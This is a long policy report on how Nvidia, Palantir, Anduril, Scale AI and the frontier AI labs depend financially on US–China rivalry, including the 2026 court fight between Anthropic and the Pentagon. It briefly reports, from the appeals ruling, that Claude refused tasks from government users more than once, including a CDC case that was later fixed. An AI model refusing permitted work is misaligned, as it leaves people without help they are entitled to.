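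This division would make it hard for Washington to trade chips for verified limits on frontier models. Huang opposes a slowdown and Amodei opposes selling the chips, so each could lobby against the part of the deal the other wants.

Verified limits might also require Nvidia's help, because one way to check them would be to monitor the chips. In August 2025 the company publicly rejected proposals to build kill switches or back doors into its products, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Chinese regulators had just summoned it over suspicions that its chips already contained such features. Later that year it developed optional software that lets data-centre owners check where their chips are. Such a tool could help catch smugglers, but a treaty would need one that owners could not switch off and that both governments trusted.

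## How far Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI depend on rivalry with China

Nvidia can quantify the sales it has lost in China. Palantir, Anduril and Scale AI have little or no business there to lose, but they benefit from the rivalry when the US government buys from them because it fears China. No budget records how much it spends for that reason, so outsiders have to estimate the amount from company revenues and contract records, and the largest figures in those records are often the least useful.

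### Contract ceilings and money committed

In the summer of 2025 the U.S. Army signed an agreement with Palantir. The Army said that it and other parts of the Pentagon could spend up to $10 billion under the agreement over a period of up to ten years, but that this was not a commitment. Many newspapers reported it as a $10 billion contract. An agreement of this kind sets terms and discounts in advance, and an agency commits money only when it orders software.

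Voidly's *PALANTIR USG INC — Department of Defense*, a copy of a federal spending record, shows one such order, for $270 million. It pays for Maven, the software that American commanders use to analyse battlefield data and identify targets, and runs to May 2029. The order appears to fall under the Army agreement. Voidly also lists a $69 million order for the Army data platform Vantage, a $56 million Navy order and a fourth order for $45 million. Together the four orders commit about $440 million, less than 5 percent of the ceiling. Other orders exist, so the true total is higher, but it would have to be many times higher to match the headline figure.

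Palantir is more careful with its own investors. Its *Form 10-K*, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, put the remaining value of its government contracts at $4.4 billion at the end of 2025. That figure excludes another $12.3 billion in agreements whose funding was not yet settled or guaranteed. Even the $4.4 billion depends on governments taking up every option and cancelling nothing, although many of the contracts let them cancel at will.

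Contract ceilings also distort the totals for the whole Pentagon. Brookings counted 657 Defense Department contracts for AI in 2024 and 1,319 in 2026. Their potential value rose from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion (the second figure is from IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*). A few agreements with high ceilings, like Palantir's, can account for most of such an increase without the Pentagon spending much more. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists instead counted money earmarked for nine prominent AI companies in the last fiscal year and found $5.8 billion, well under 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

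### How Other Transaction agreements hide totals

An Other Transaction agreement lets the Pentagon buy quickly, without following many ordinary contracting rules, including the usual laws on competition and contract disputes. The Pentagon and the seller can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the data and the intellectual property. NASA first used such agreements in the 1950s, during the space race.

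Typically, the Pentagon describes a problem, companies respond with short papers, slides or a video demonstration, and the Pentagon picks one or more companies to build a prototype. Until 2016 a company with a successful prototype could wait years for a production contract, and many start-ups ran out of money first. Congress then let the Pentagon move from prototype to production without another competition. By 2024 the department was making 7,400 of these agreements a year, worth $18 billion, up from about 1,700 in 2019. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made them a preferred way of buying software in 2025.

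The public can see little of this. The Pentagon sends Congress an annual list of the agreements but does not publish it, and the Bulletin found that they are missing from USAspending, the usual database for looking up government contracts. The department's inspector general reported in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon did not know how many agreements it had or what they were worth. In September 2025 congressional auditors found that its data were still poor. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged these agreements in some cases but also called them a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals.

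Publicly recorded awards can be a small part of the total. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) reports that Palantir won 40 percent of the unclassified money that the Pentagon awarded in fiscal 2025 through commercial solutions openings, the pitching process just described. That share came to only $27 million.

Contract databases miss some of Palantir's government sales. Defense One (2026), using figures from the contract tracker GovTribe, reported in August that the company had received $3.2 billion in federal commitments since 2024. Palantir's US government revenue was $1.855 billion in 2025, up 55 percent, according to a copy of its results on Equibles, a financial data site. That implies about $3.05 billion for 2024 and 2025 together, before counting 2026, when these sales grew even faster. Other Transaction agreements, classified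 contracts, sales through other suppliers and the delay between an order and the work may each account for some of the difference. For a listed company, reported revenue is therefore a better measure of dependence on government than contract databases.

### Where Palantir's money comes from

Palantir's revenue reached $2.313 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly double the figure a year earlier. Governments worldwide supplied just under half, based on the totals in 金融界's *Palantir(PLTR.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The US government supplied $953 million and American companies $984 million, according to Gerut's *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (2026).

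The US government accounts for 41 percent of Palantir's revenue, the same share as a year earlier. In 6ix's *Palantir Technologies (NASDAQ:PLTR) Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives told investors that this was the first quarter in which American companies had paid Palantir more than the US government did. But sales to those companies have mainly reduced the share of revenue that comes from abroad, which fell from 26 percent in 2025 to 16 percent. Some of the commercial revenue also depends indirectly on the Pentagon. One of the customers the executives praised on the call was L3Harris, a large defence contractor.

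Several of Palantir's US government customers have nothing to do with China. *Palantir Technologies*, a page on Ithildin, an anonymous website that compiles contract records, attributes $2.31 billion of the company's $3.4 billion in federal commitments to the Defense Department, or 68 percent. The health, homeland security, justice and treasury departments follow. The source is weak, and its records probably understate the military's share because they omit secret work, but no better breakdown is public. If the Defense Department also accounts for 68 percent of Palantir's current US government revenue, it provides about 28 percent of the company's total revenue.

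Immigration enforcement is a growing part of the rest. Palantir signed an agreement with the Department of Homeland Security in February 2026 that SiliconANGLE (2026) expected to raise the government's share of its revenue. According to Bloomberg Government's *Q1, Q2 DHS Spending Spike Boosts Agency Contracts* (2026), border enforcement drove the department's contract commitments to $30.1 billion in the first half of the fiscal year. Palantir also has a contract with the Agriculture Department for a programme called One Farmer, One File. A US–China détente would not change any of this.

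Even the military work is only partly about China. Maven began as a way to analyse video of the Islamic State group. Free Malaysia Today's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the United States was using it in a war with Iran and had carried out thousands of strikes in three weeks. That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) puts the deadline at the end of September.

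Feinberg wrote in a memo obtained by DefenseScoop that the change would provide "stable funding". Congress still votes on the money each year, but officials find it much harder to drop an established programme than to let a trial lapse. Maven would therefore probably survive better relations with China, since the Pentagon has other uses for it.

Wars in which the United States is not fighting affect Palantir's financial results less than its publicity might suggest. The company told investors that its operations related to Ukraine and Israel were not material to its results. The war in Ukraine may have helped persuade the Pentagon to buy more military software, but that effect would appear in Palantir's US sales, where nobody can separate it from the effect of rivalry with China.

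Palantir may have more to lose if US officials change their minds about the company than if they reach an agreement with China. It won about half of the $3.2 billion in GovTribe's tally without competition. The law allows this for reasons such as urgency or the lack of another capable supplier, but Defense One noted that Feinberg cited none of them in a memo directing spending to Palantir. A later administration could direct the money elsewhere.

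### What each form of détente would cost Palantir

A company's exposure is roughly the share of its revenue that comes from defence, multiplied by the fraction of that spending that a given form of détente would cut. Palantir gets 28 percent of its revenue from defence. At that share, defence would account for about $2.4 billion of the roughly $8.53 billion in revenue the company forecasts for 2026. The fraction cut has to be assumed, and it differs greatly between the three forms of détente.

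| Form of détente | Assumed cut in Pentagon spending on Palantir | Share of total revenue lost | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| Trade opening | 0–5% | 0–1.4% | up to $120 million |
| Verified limits, on target selection only | 20% | 5.6% | $480 million |
| Verified limits that end Maven | 60% | 17% | $1.4 billion |

The estimate of zero effect from an incident channel is consistent with events so far. Palantir raised its revenue forecast on 2 November 2026, more than five weeks after Washington and Beijing announced such a channel.

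Opening trade with China would have little direct effect on Palantir either. The company does not host its software in China or consider sales to the Chinese Communist Party, and it warns investors that this policy may limit its growth. The policy is some evidence of conviction, but it probably costs Palantir little, because Beijing would hardly put its data into software from a company that the CIA's investment arm helped to fund, and Palantir's American customers would object if it did. The 5 percent cut in the table assumes that warmer relations would lead Congress to trim military software budgets. That figure is probably too high, since selling chips to China would not resolve the dispute over Taiwan.

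The financial effect of verified limits is harder to estimate because it depends so much on what they cover. A rule that a person must approve every strike might cost Palantir nothing, since Maven can present targets to a human officer and keep a record of the decision. The company could also sell software for checking compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency used Palantir's software to plan inspections in Iran after the 2015 nuclear deal.

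A ban on software that selects targets would remove some of Maven's functions and leave others, such as tracking supplies and combining data on a map. The loss shown in the table for this case, a fifth of Palantir's Pentagon work, is a guess. The larger estimate, 60 percent, assumes that a limit would end Maven completely, and is based on Maven's approximate share of the money in the four orders described above.

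The same orders also suggest that the estimate is too high. Spread over a little more than three years, $270 million is about $85 million a year, or 1 percent of Palantir's expected 2026 revenue. That share is too low because the Pentagon can add money to the order and other contracts also pay for Maven. A range of 1 to 17 percent is about as precise as the public records allow.

A verified limit could also cost Palantir sales that have nothing to do with China, whereas a general easing of US–China tension would not. Software that finds Chinese ships can be adapted to find Iranian missile launchers, and an inspector could not easily approve it for one purpose and forbid it for the other.

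Palantir could afford any of these losses. Its revenue grew by almost $390 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, or about $1.5 billion at an annual rate, so another quarter of similar growth would replace even the largest loss in the table. Palantir may still fight to avoid a loss, but it does not need rivalry with China to stay in business.

### Anduril's narrower business

Anduril is smaller than Palantir, and nearly all its revenue comes from defence and border security. It is privately owned and does not publish full accounts. Its revenue was about $1 billion in 2024 and roughly doubled the next year. A 20 percent cut in military orders would reduce its revenue by nearly 20 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for Palantir.

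Anduril's largest contract figure is again a ceiling. In March 2026 the Army signed an enterprise agreement that allows up to $20 billion of purchases from Anduril over as long as ten years and replaces more than 120 purchasing arrangements. The first order under it, for software to help defend against drones, was worth $87 million. Anduril also took over the Army's combat headset programme from Microsoft in 2025. That programme had a ceiling of about $22 billion when Microsoft won it, but the Army spent only a fraction of that before becoming dissatisfied with the product.

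Some of Anduril's main products have a fairly clear connection to China. The Air Force wants robotic fighters largely because it expects to be outnumbered in the western Pacific, and in 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics to build the first ones. Australia agreed in 2025 to pay A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Anduril's underwater drones, in large part out of concern about Chinese naval power. Taiwan has also bought Anduril's attack drones.

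Anduril's other products would sell even without rivalry with China. Its early business included surveillance towers on the Mexican border. In 2022 US Special Operations Command gave it a contract worth up to almost $1 billion to counter small drones, which American troops were then facing in the Middle East. The Marine Corps followed in 2025 with a similar contract worth up to $642 million. The wars in Ukraine and Iran have since increased demand for such defences.

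A trade opening would cost Anduril little unless Beijing asked for fewer American weapons for Taiwan as part of a wider bargain. The company could then lose those orders even without an agreement on AI. The cost of a verified limit on autonomous weapons would depend on its scope. If it covered only machines that attack people without human approval, jammers and interceptors would be exempt, and Anduril might keep its robotic fighter by leaving a pilot or controller in charge of the weapons. A ban on the aircraft themselves would take away one of the products the company is relying on for its future. Anduril is spending about $1 billion on an Ohio factory to make such systems in large numbers, and the factory will need orders long after the first contract is signed.

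### Scale AI after the Meta deal

Scale AI was never mainly a defence company. Its revenue was about $870 million in 2024, most of it from preparing training data for AI developers such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. In 2022 it won a Pentagon agreement with a ceiling of $249 million, and in 2025 it added an Army research contract worth up to $99 million and another Pentagon agreement worth up to $100 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent the whole 2022 ceiling in a single year, that would have equalled only about 29% of Scale's 2024 revenue.

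Thunderforge, a project the Pentagon began in 2025, is unusually dependent on rivalry with China. It uses AI agents to help officers plan military operations, and its first users were to be the American commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. But planning software is useful against any opponent, and a verified limit on weapons might not affect it.

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to run Meta's AI work. Meta's stake has no voting rights, but rival AI developers did not want a supplier so close to Meta, and OpenAI and Google cut back their business with Scale. In July Scale laid off 14 percent of its staff and said it would expand its work for governments and other large organisations. Defence may therefore matter more to Scale now than before the sale, although the company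 has not published figures to confirm this.

Meta, Scale's largest shareholder, would gain far more from good trade relations with China than it could from Scale's Pentagon contracts. Advertisers based in China, many of them retailers selling to foreign customers, brought Meta about $18 billion in 2024, more than twenty times Scale's revenue that year. The sale also changed Wang's own financial position, and he now works for Meta, which makes its money from advertising.

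### What investors expect

Owners have a stake in future sales as well as present ones, because investors have paid for both. Venture capital investment in defence technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited by the Bulletin. Private investment in the hundred leading private defence firms grew from $230 million in 2016 to $86 billion in 2025. The money has attracted companies from other industries, such as Sion Power, which made batteries for electric cars and now offers them for military drones.

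Anduril shows how much growth such investments require. Investors valued it at $30.5 billion in June 2025, and reports in 2026 put its valuation in a further round at about $60 billion, or about thirty times its 2025 revenue. A traditional contractor such as Lockheed Martin is usually worth about twice its annual sales. At that multiple, Anduril would need $30 billion of annual revenue to justify the $60 billion valuation. If investors valued it at six times sales because its software is more profitable, it would need $10 billion. The Army agreement would contribute an average of only $2 billion a year, even if the Army spent the full ceiling.

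To grow that much, Anduril needs the United States and its allies to make autonomous weapons a large part of their forces, and the main American argument for doing so is the prospect of a war with China. Demand from Ukraine and the Middle East is only a partial substitute, because those wars have mostly shown the value of cheap drones and cheap defences against them, which many companies can make. Robotic fighters and large underwater drones make most sense over the distances of the Pacific. A verified limit agreed in the next few years could therefore destroy much of the future growth that Anduril's investors paid for, while leaving its current contracts intact.

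The same reasoning applies less well to Palantir. It was worth about $430 billion in early November, or fifty times its expected 2026 revenue. If a limit on target selection cost it $480 million a year in revenue and investors also paid forty times revenue instead of fifty, its value would fall by about $108 billion, or a quarter. Less than a quarter of that loss would come from the lost contracts, and the rest from investors' lower expectations.

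But investors' expectations of Palantir rest mainly on its commercial business. Gerut writes that they watch its sales to American companies most closely, as evidence that businesses as well as governments will pay for AI software. After Palantir announced the fastest growth in its history, its shares rose briefly, then fell 3.6 percent in after-hours trading amid a wider sell-off of technology stocks. A fall of that size cuts the company's market value by about $15 billion, roughly six times what the Pentagon pays it in a year. Palantir's executives and other large shareholders therefore have more reason to worry about how investors feel about AI than about a treaty on targeting software.

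Venture funds that own shares in Anduril have no commercial business of that kind to fall back on. They typically have about ten years to return money to their own investors, so they need other investors to keep expecting Anduril to grow until they can sell. An easing of the rivalry could lower those expectations and hurt the funds before Anduril lost any orders.

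## What national security work is worth to the frontier labs

Unlike Anduril's investors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not need the Pentagon to buy far more than it does today, because businesses and consumers already pay them many times what any defence agency has promised. Even so, all three moved from restricting military work to seeking it, and Elon Musk's xAI joined them. In 2026 Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer by refusing to allow two uses of its models, and the government's response threatened to cost the company far more than the contract was worth.

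### From bans to classified networks

In 2017 Google agreed to help with Maven, then a Pentagon project to identify objects in drone video. The next year, about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of "the business of war", and roughly a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

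OpenAI's terms also banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase. Google withdrew its pledge in February 2025. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) discusses the two reversals together. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained Google's change by citing global competition in AI, in which they thought democracies should lead. xAI, founded in 2023, does not seem to have had a comparable ban.

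American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic kept its general restrictions but made exceptions for selected government agencies. By January 2026, it let military customers use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It had never allowed them to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

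The Pentagon made its first large awards to the labs in July 2025, when its AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military and office work. Each agreement was worth up to $200 million.

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon said that eight companies had agreed to run their technology on its classified networks. They were OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI) and Reflection (a start-up that had not yet released a model). Anthropic was not among them. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed almost nothing about the contracts except that they allowed all "lawful operational use".

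### A small share of revenue

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was capped at $200 million over two years, or an average of $100 million a year. That is about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's sales, which were running at more than $30 billion a year by April 2026. The same amount would be about 0.8 percent of OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which was about $13 billion, and about 0.025 percent of the revenue of Google's parent company, which is about $400 billion.

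xAI is an exception, because its own revenue in 2025 was reportedly only a few hundred million dollars. But SpaceX earns billions from government launches and satellites, so it has reason to please the Pentagon with or without an AI contract.

The labs have grown fast, so the shares are probably smaller by now, unless the classified agreements are much larger than the first awards. Either way, a détente that ended all this work would barely affect the finances of Google or OpenAI. Direct income from the Pentagon therefore does little to explain what the labs say about China.

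Anthropic's sales to defence contractors are worth much more. It told the district court that the government's measures, if fully enforced, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic was asking the court for protection, so it had reason to give a high estimate, but the government offered no evidence against that figure. Contractors also use Claude for ordinary work such as writing software, and most would presumably continue to do so if relations with China improved.

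### Gains outside the contracts

Government help with data centres could be worth far more to the labs than the contracts. In January 2025 Sam Altman joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion of private money on data centres. That July Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available. In October OpenAI asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, and warned that China was adding electricity supply much faster than the United States.

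If such help cut the cost of a $500 billion programme by 1 percent, it would save $5 billion, twenty-five times the ceiling of OpenAI's Pentagon award. A lab could benefit without a military contract. But the labs rely heavily on competition with China to argue for this help, so an easing of the rivalry could weaken their case. Verified limits on training would weaken it most directly, because they would also reduce the need for new data centres.

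The contracts gave the labs access to officials. Through a lawsuit, The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records, which show that all four companies could receive briefings on military operations and threats. The companies would also comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of their own products. Google was to brief officials on the AI "tactics and techniques of adversaries".

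Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected that companies have a conflict of interest when they assess their own risks, and that they tend to emphasise risks that suit them, such as an arms race. These clauses are stronger evidence for the critics' loop than any executive's speech, because they give sellers a formal part in telling the buyer about the threat. But they do not show what the companies said in the briefings, and the Pentagon could hardly understand frontier models without talking to the people who build them.

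Protection from regulation is harder to value, because a company that convinces the government that it is strategically important also gives the government a reason to interfere. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models were shut down in 2026 over security concerns, and the company could release them only after reaching an agreement with the administration in June, according to TechSpot.

Official approval may matter most to a company that is about to sell shares. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to do so, and Karpf noted that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret security clearance after an 18-month review, which might well reassure a bank deciding whether to trust Claude with its data. When the government turned against Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers contacted the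 company with concerns, and investors raised similar ones.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions on Claude's use with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

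Dario Amodei argued that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. Warren pointed out that the Pentagon already buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data, so a good deal of surveillance could be lawful. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it wanted one.

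The Pentagon had some reason to worry about depending on a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company to ask for an exception. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its bans. It could not see what military users asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

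On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said he might declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary could sabotage military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the military can't do without it.

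Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He gave the Pentagon up to six months to replace Claude, and signed the formal designation on 3 March.

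Still, the government kept working with Anthropic. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". After the ban, American forces used Claude to identify targets in Iran, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. In April White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

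### Two courts, two rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law meant to prevent sabotage. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

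Lin relied partly on a memo in which Michael justified the designation by saying Anthropic had behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Michael also complained in the memo about the company's terms, so it does not prove by itself that criticism was the main reason. But the wider measures do suggest punishment, because the Pentagon could have solved a contract problem by ending the contract, without forbidding, for example, an aircraft maker's accountants to use Claude.

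In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good argument for dropping Anthropic as a military supplier, which Lin's ruling allowed.

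The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military supplies in wartime. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

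The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also noted that Claude had more than once refused tasks from government users. Lin had examined one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

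On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the decision, arguing that it exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026) expected the court to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

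For now, the appeals court's decision keeps Claude out of military systems, including contractors' work on them. In September the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and to contractors for non-military work. Some contractors may leave anyway. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers, advised them to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

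### How OpenAI and Google acted

OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on the day Trump banned Anthropic. Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI took the work even though he said publicly that the government should not have labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The contract lets OpenAI send engineers to help military staff use its models, including at combat commands.

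OpenAI says its agreement with the Pentagon forbids using its models to conduct mass domestic surveillance, direct autonomous weapons or make high-stakes automated decisions. If so, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI much of what it had refused Anthropic, possibly because OpenAI's limits are weaker. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allows use for all lawful purposes and ties the limits largely to existing laws and Pentagon policies. No American law bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy on them.

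Amodei took this view in a memo to his staff, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He was describing a rival that had just won the business Anthropic had lost, but outsiders cannot easily prove him wrong because the Pentagon blacked out the whole section on oversight before releasing the contract. The other explanation, which fits Lin's findings, is that the terms mattered less than Anthropic's public defiance, and both explanations could be true.

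Google also signed an agreement for classified networks. The contract records released so far contain no section on oversight, but they do not include that agreement, so Google may have negotiated limits that outsiders have not seen.

Technology companies took the Pentagon's work without necessarily approving of its methods. Four trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic. One of them, CCIA, whose members include Google, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court had left contractors less certain of what could get them excluded.

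### What employee protest changed

Before Hegseth's deadline, several hundred Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. In March, employees of both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in the Washington case. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies supported Anthropic in the San Francisco case, warning that the government's actions would discourage experts from debating the technology's dangers.

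Lin cited the San Francisco brief as evidence that the government had discouraged free speech, so the employees had some influence on her ruling, but they had less on their employers. After criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on domestic surveillance to their agreement within days, but neither Google nor OpenAI gave up its contract.

The Google protest of 2018 achieved much more, but Google was then giving up a small contract and faced no official penalty. By 2026 the employees were asking their companies to risk the treatment Anthropic was receiving, while competitors waited to take the work. Google had also become less tolerant of protest, and in 2024 it fired about fifty people after sit-ins over a contract with the Israeli government. Even after the 2018 protest succeeded at Google, the Pentagon still continued Maven with other suppliers, including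 Palantir.

### What Anthropic risked and what the government can demand

Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that a frontier lab will give up money for a stated principle. Amodei knew on 26 February that Hegseth was threatening to cut the company off from every federal agency and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. Backing down would have saved the contract and removed a serious danger to the business before a share sale.

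The refusal also had advantages. Claude topped Apple's app chart within days, and government lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen. Lin replied that her order had shielded the company from most of the damage. Anthropic could not have counted on either the order or the publicity when it refused, though it may have expected to lose staff and reputation if it gave in.

How far this applies to a détente depends on what the détente would limit. Anthropic could support a verified ban on lethal autonomous weapons without losing any business it currently accepts. But Amodei objected because he thought Claude was not reliable enough, so he might want to lift his own restriction once the models improved, which a treaty would prevent. A limit on training frontier models would affect nearly all of Anthropic's revenue, and its willingness to lose a Pentagon contract is a poor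 guide to whether it would accept such a limit.

Google and OpenAI have not had to make the same choice, since the Pentagon gave them terms they could accept. But they saw what happened to a company that refused. An unnamed source in the technology contracting industry told Nextgov/FCW in April that contractors feared being disqualified for their public positions and past decisions, however good their work, according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026).

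This dispute complicates the critics' view that companies steer the government. The government used its power as a customer to discipline a company, and it quickly found other suppliers. Labs may repeat an administration's line on China partly because they are afraid to contradict it. Amodei still called for a slowdown and talks with Beijing in September, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its systems. But a more cautious executive might decide that a policy the president opposes is not worth defending.

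The same power could help a president who wanted an agreement with China. A lab that objected to inspectors would be resisting a government that controls permits for its data centres and can frighten its customers. The courts may narrow what the Pentagon can do to a supplier, but Lin's ruling would still let the government stop buying from a lab that refused to cooperate.

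## Whose interests shaped the National Security Commission on AI

NSCAI is the critics' best example of companies influencing the government, whereas in the Anthropic dispute the government put pressure on a company. Eric Schmidt invested in AI companies while he chaired the commission, and four other members worked for companies that sell cloud computing to the Pentagon. Congress adopted many of the commission's proposals. The commission also wrote a chapter on arms control, which shows what it thought about agreements with China.

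### Who chose the members

Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, was the key lawmaker behind the commission, according to the American Institute of Physics. President Trump signed the defence act that created it in August 2018. Under the act, senior members of six congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen members, the Pentagon chose two, and the Commerce Department chose one. In his *Statement on Signing the John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act*, Trump (2018) objected that Congress could not appoint most of a body's members and also place it in the executive branch. He said his administration would treat the commission as independent.

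Five members came from large technology companies, counting Schmidt, who had stepped down as Alphabet's executive chairman but still owned billions of dollars of its shares. Both parties chose people from the industry, Inside Defense reported. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee picked Schmidt, and its senior Democrat picked Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research labs. Two other House Republicans chose Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle. The Pentagon chose Andrew Moore, a university dean who was about to take over AI at Google's cloud business.

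Chris Darby ran In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' fund, which Gilman Louie had founded before becoming a venture capitalist. Senator Mark Warner first gave Darby's seat on the commission to Senator Martin Heinrich, but the Senate Ethics Committee advised that Heinrich could not serve.

Ten of the commission's fifteen members, including a NASA scientist, a university president and a former telecommunications regulator, did not come from large technology companies. But some had other reasons to favour military spending. Robert Work, the vice chairman, was a director of the missile maker Raytheon, and Louie advised both Google and Lockheed Martin. Work had also started the Maven project in 2017, when he was deputy defence secretary, so his enthusiasm for military AI predated the commission.

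The companies were also competitors. When the commission began, Oracle and Amazon were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud contract. But they could easily agree that the government should buy more cloud computing.

### What the commission recommended

The final report came out in March 2021. In their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work called $40 billion for AI research "a modest down payment" and envisaged "hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years". The $40 billion seems to be a yearly total, made up of $32 billion for civilian research by 2026 and $8 billion for the Pentagon by 2025.

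Many of the other proposals in NSCAI's *Final Report* would not have brought the members' companies any obvious business. The commission wanted a White House council on technology, an academy to train digital experts for the government, and easier immigration for skilled workers. It also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips. The table covers the proposals with the clearest commercial stakes and two with little or none.

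| Recommendation | Who among the members could gain | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Double civilian AI research funding every year, to $32 billion by 2026 | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, when researchers rent their computers | About $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, against a target of $16 billion |
| Shared computing and data for researchers | The same four companies | Congress ordered a plan, and a pilot opened in 2024 |
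| A common digital infrastructure for the Pentagon by 2025, and faster purchasing | The same four companies, and investors in defence start-ups | The four companies won places on a $9 billion cloud programme in 2022 |
| About $35 billion for American chip factories | Investors in chip companies, and the cloud companies as buyers | The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion |
| Controls on selling chipmaking equipment to China | No member's company directly | The Commerce Department imposed them in October 2022 |
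| A technology council led by the vice president | No member's company directly | President Biden did not create one |

Not everything in the last column resulted from the commission's work. The Pentagon, for example, had been planning a large cloud purchase since 2017. The $9 billion figure for that purchase is a contract ceiling.

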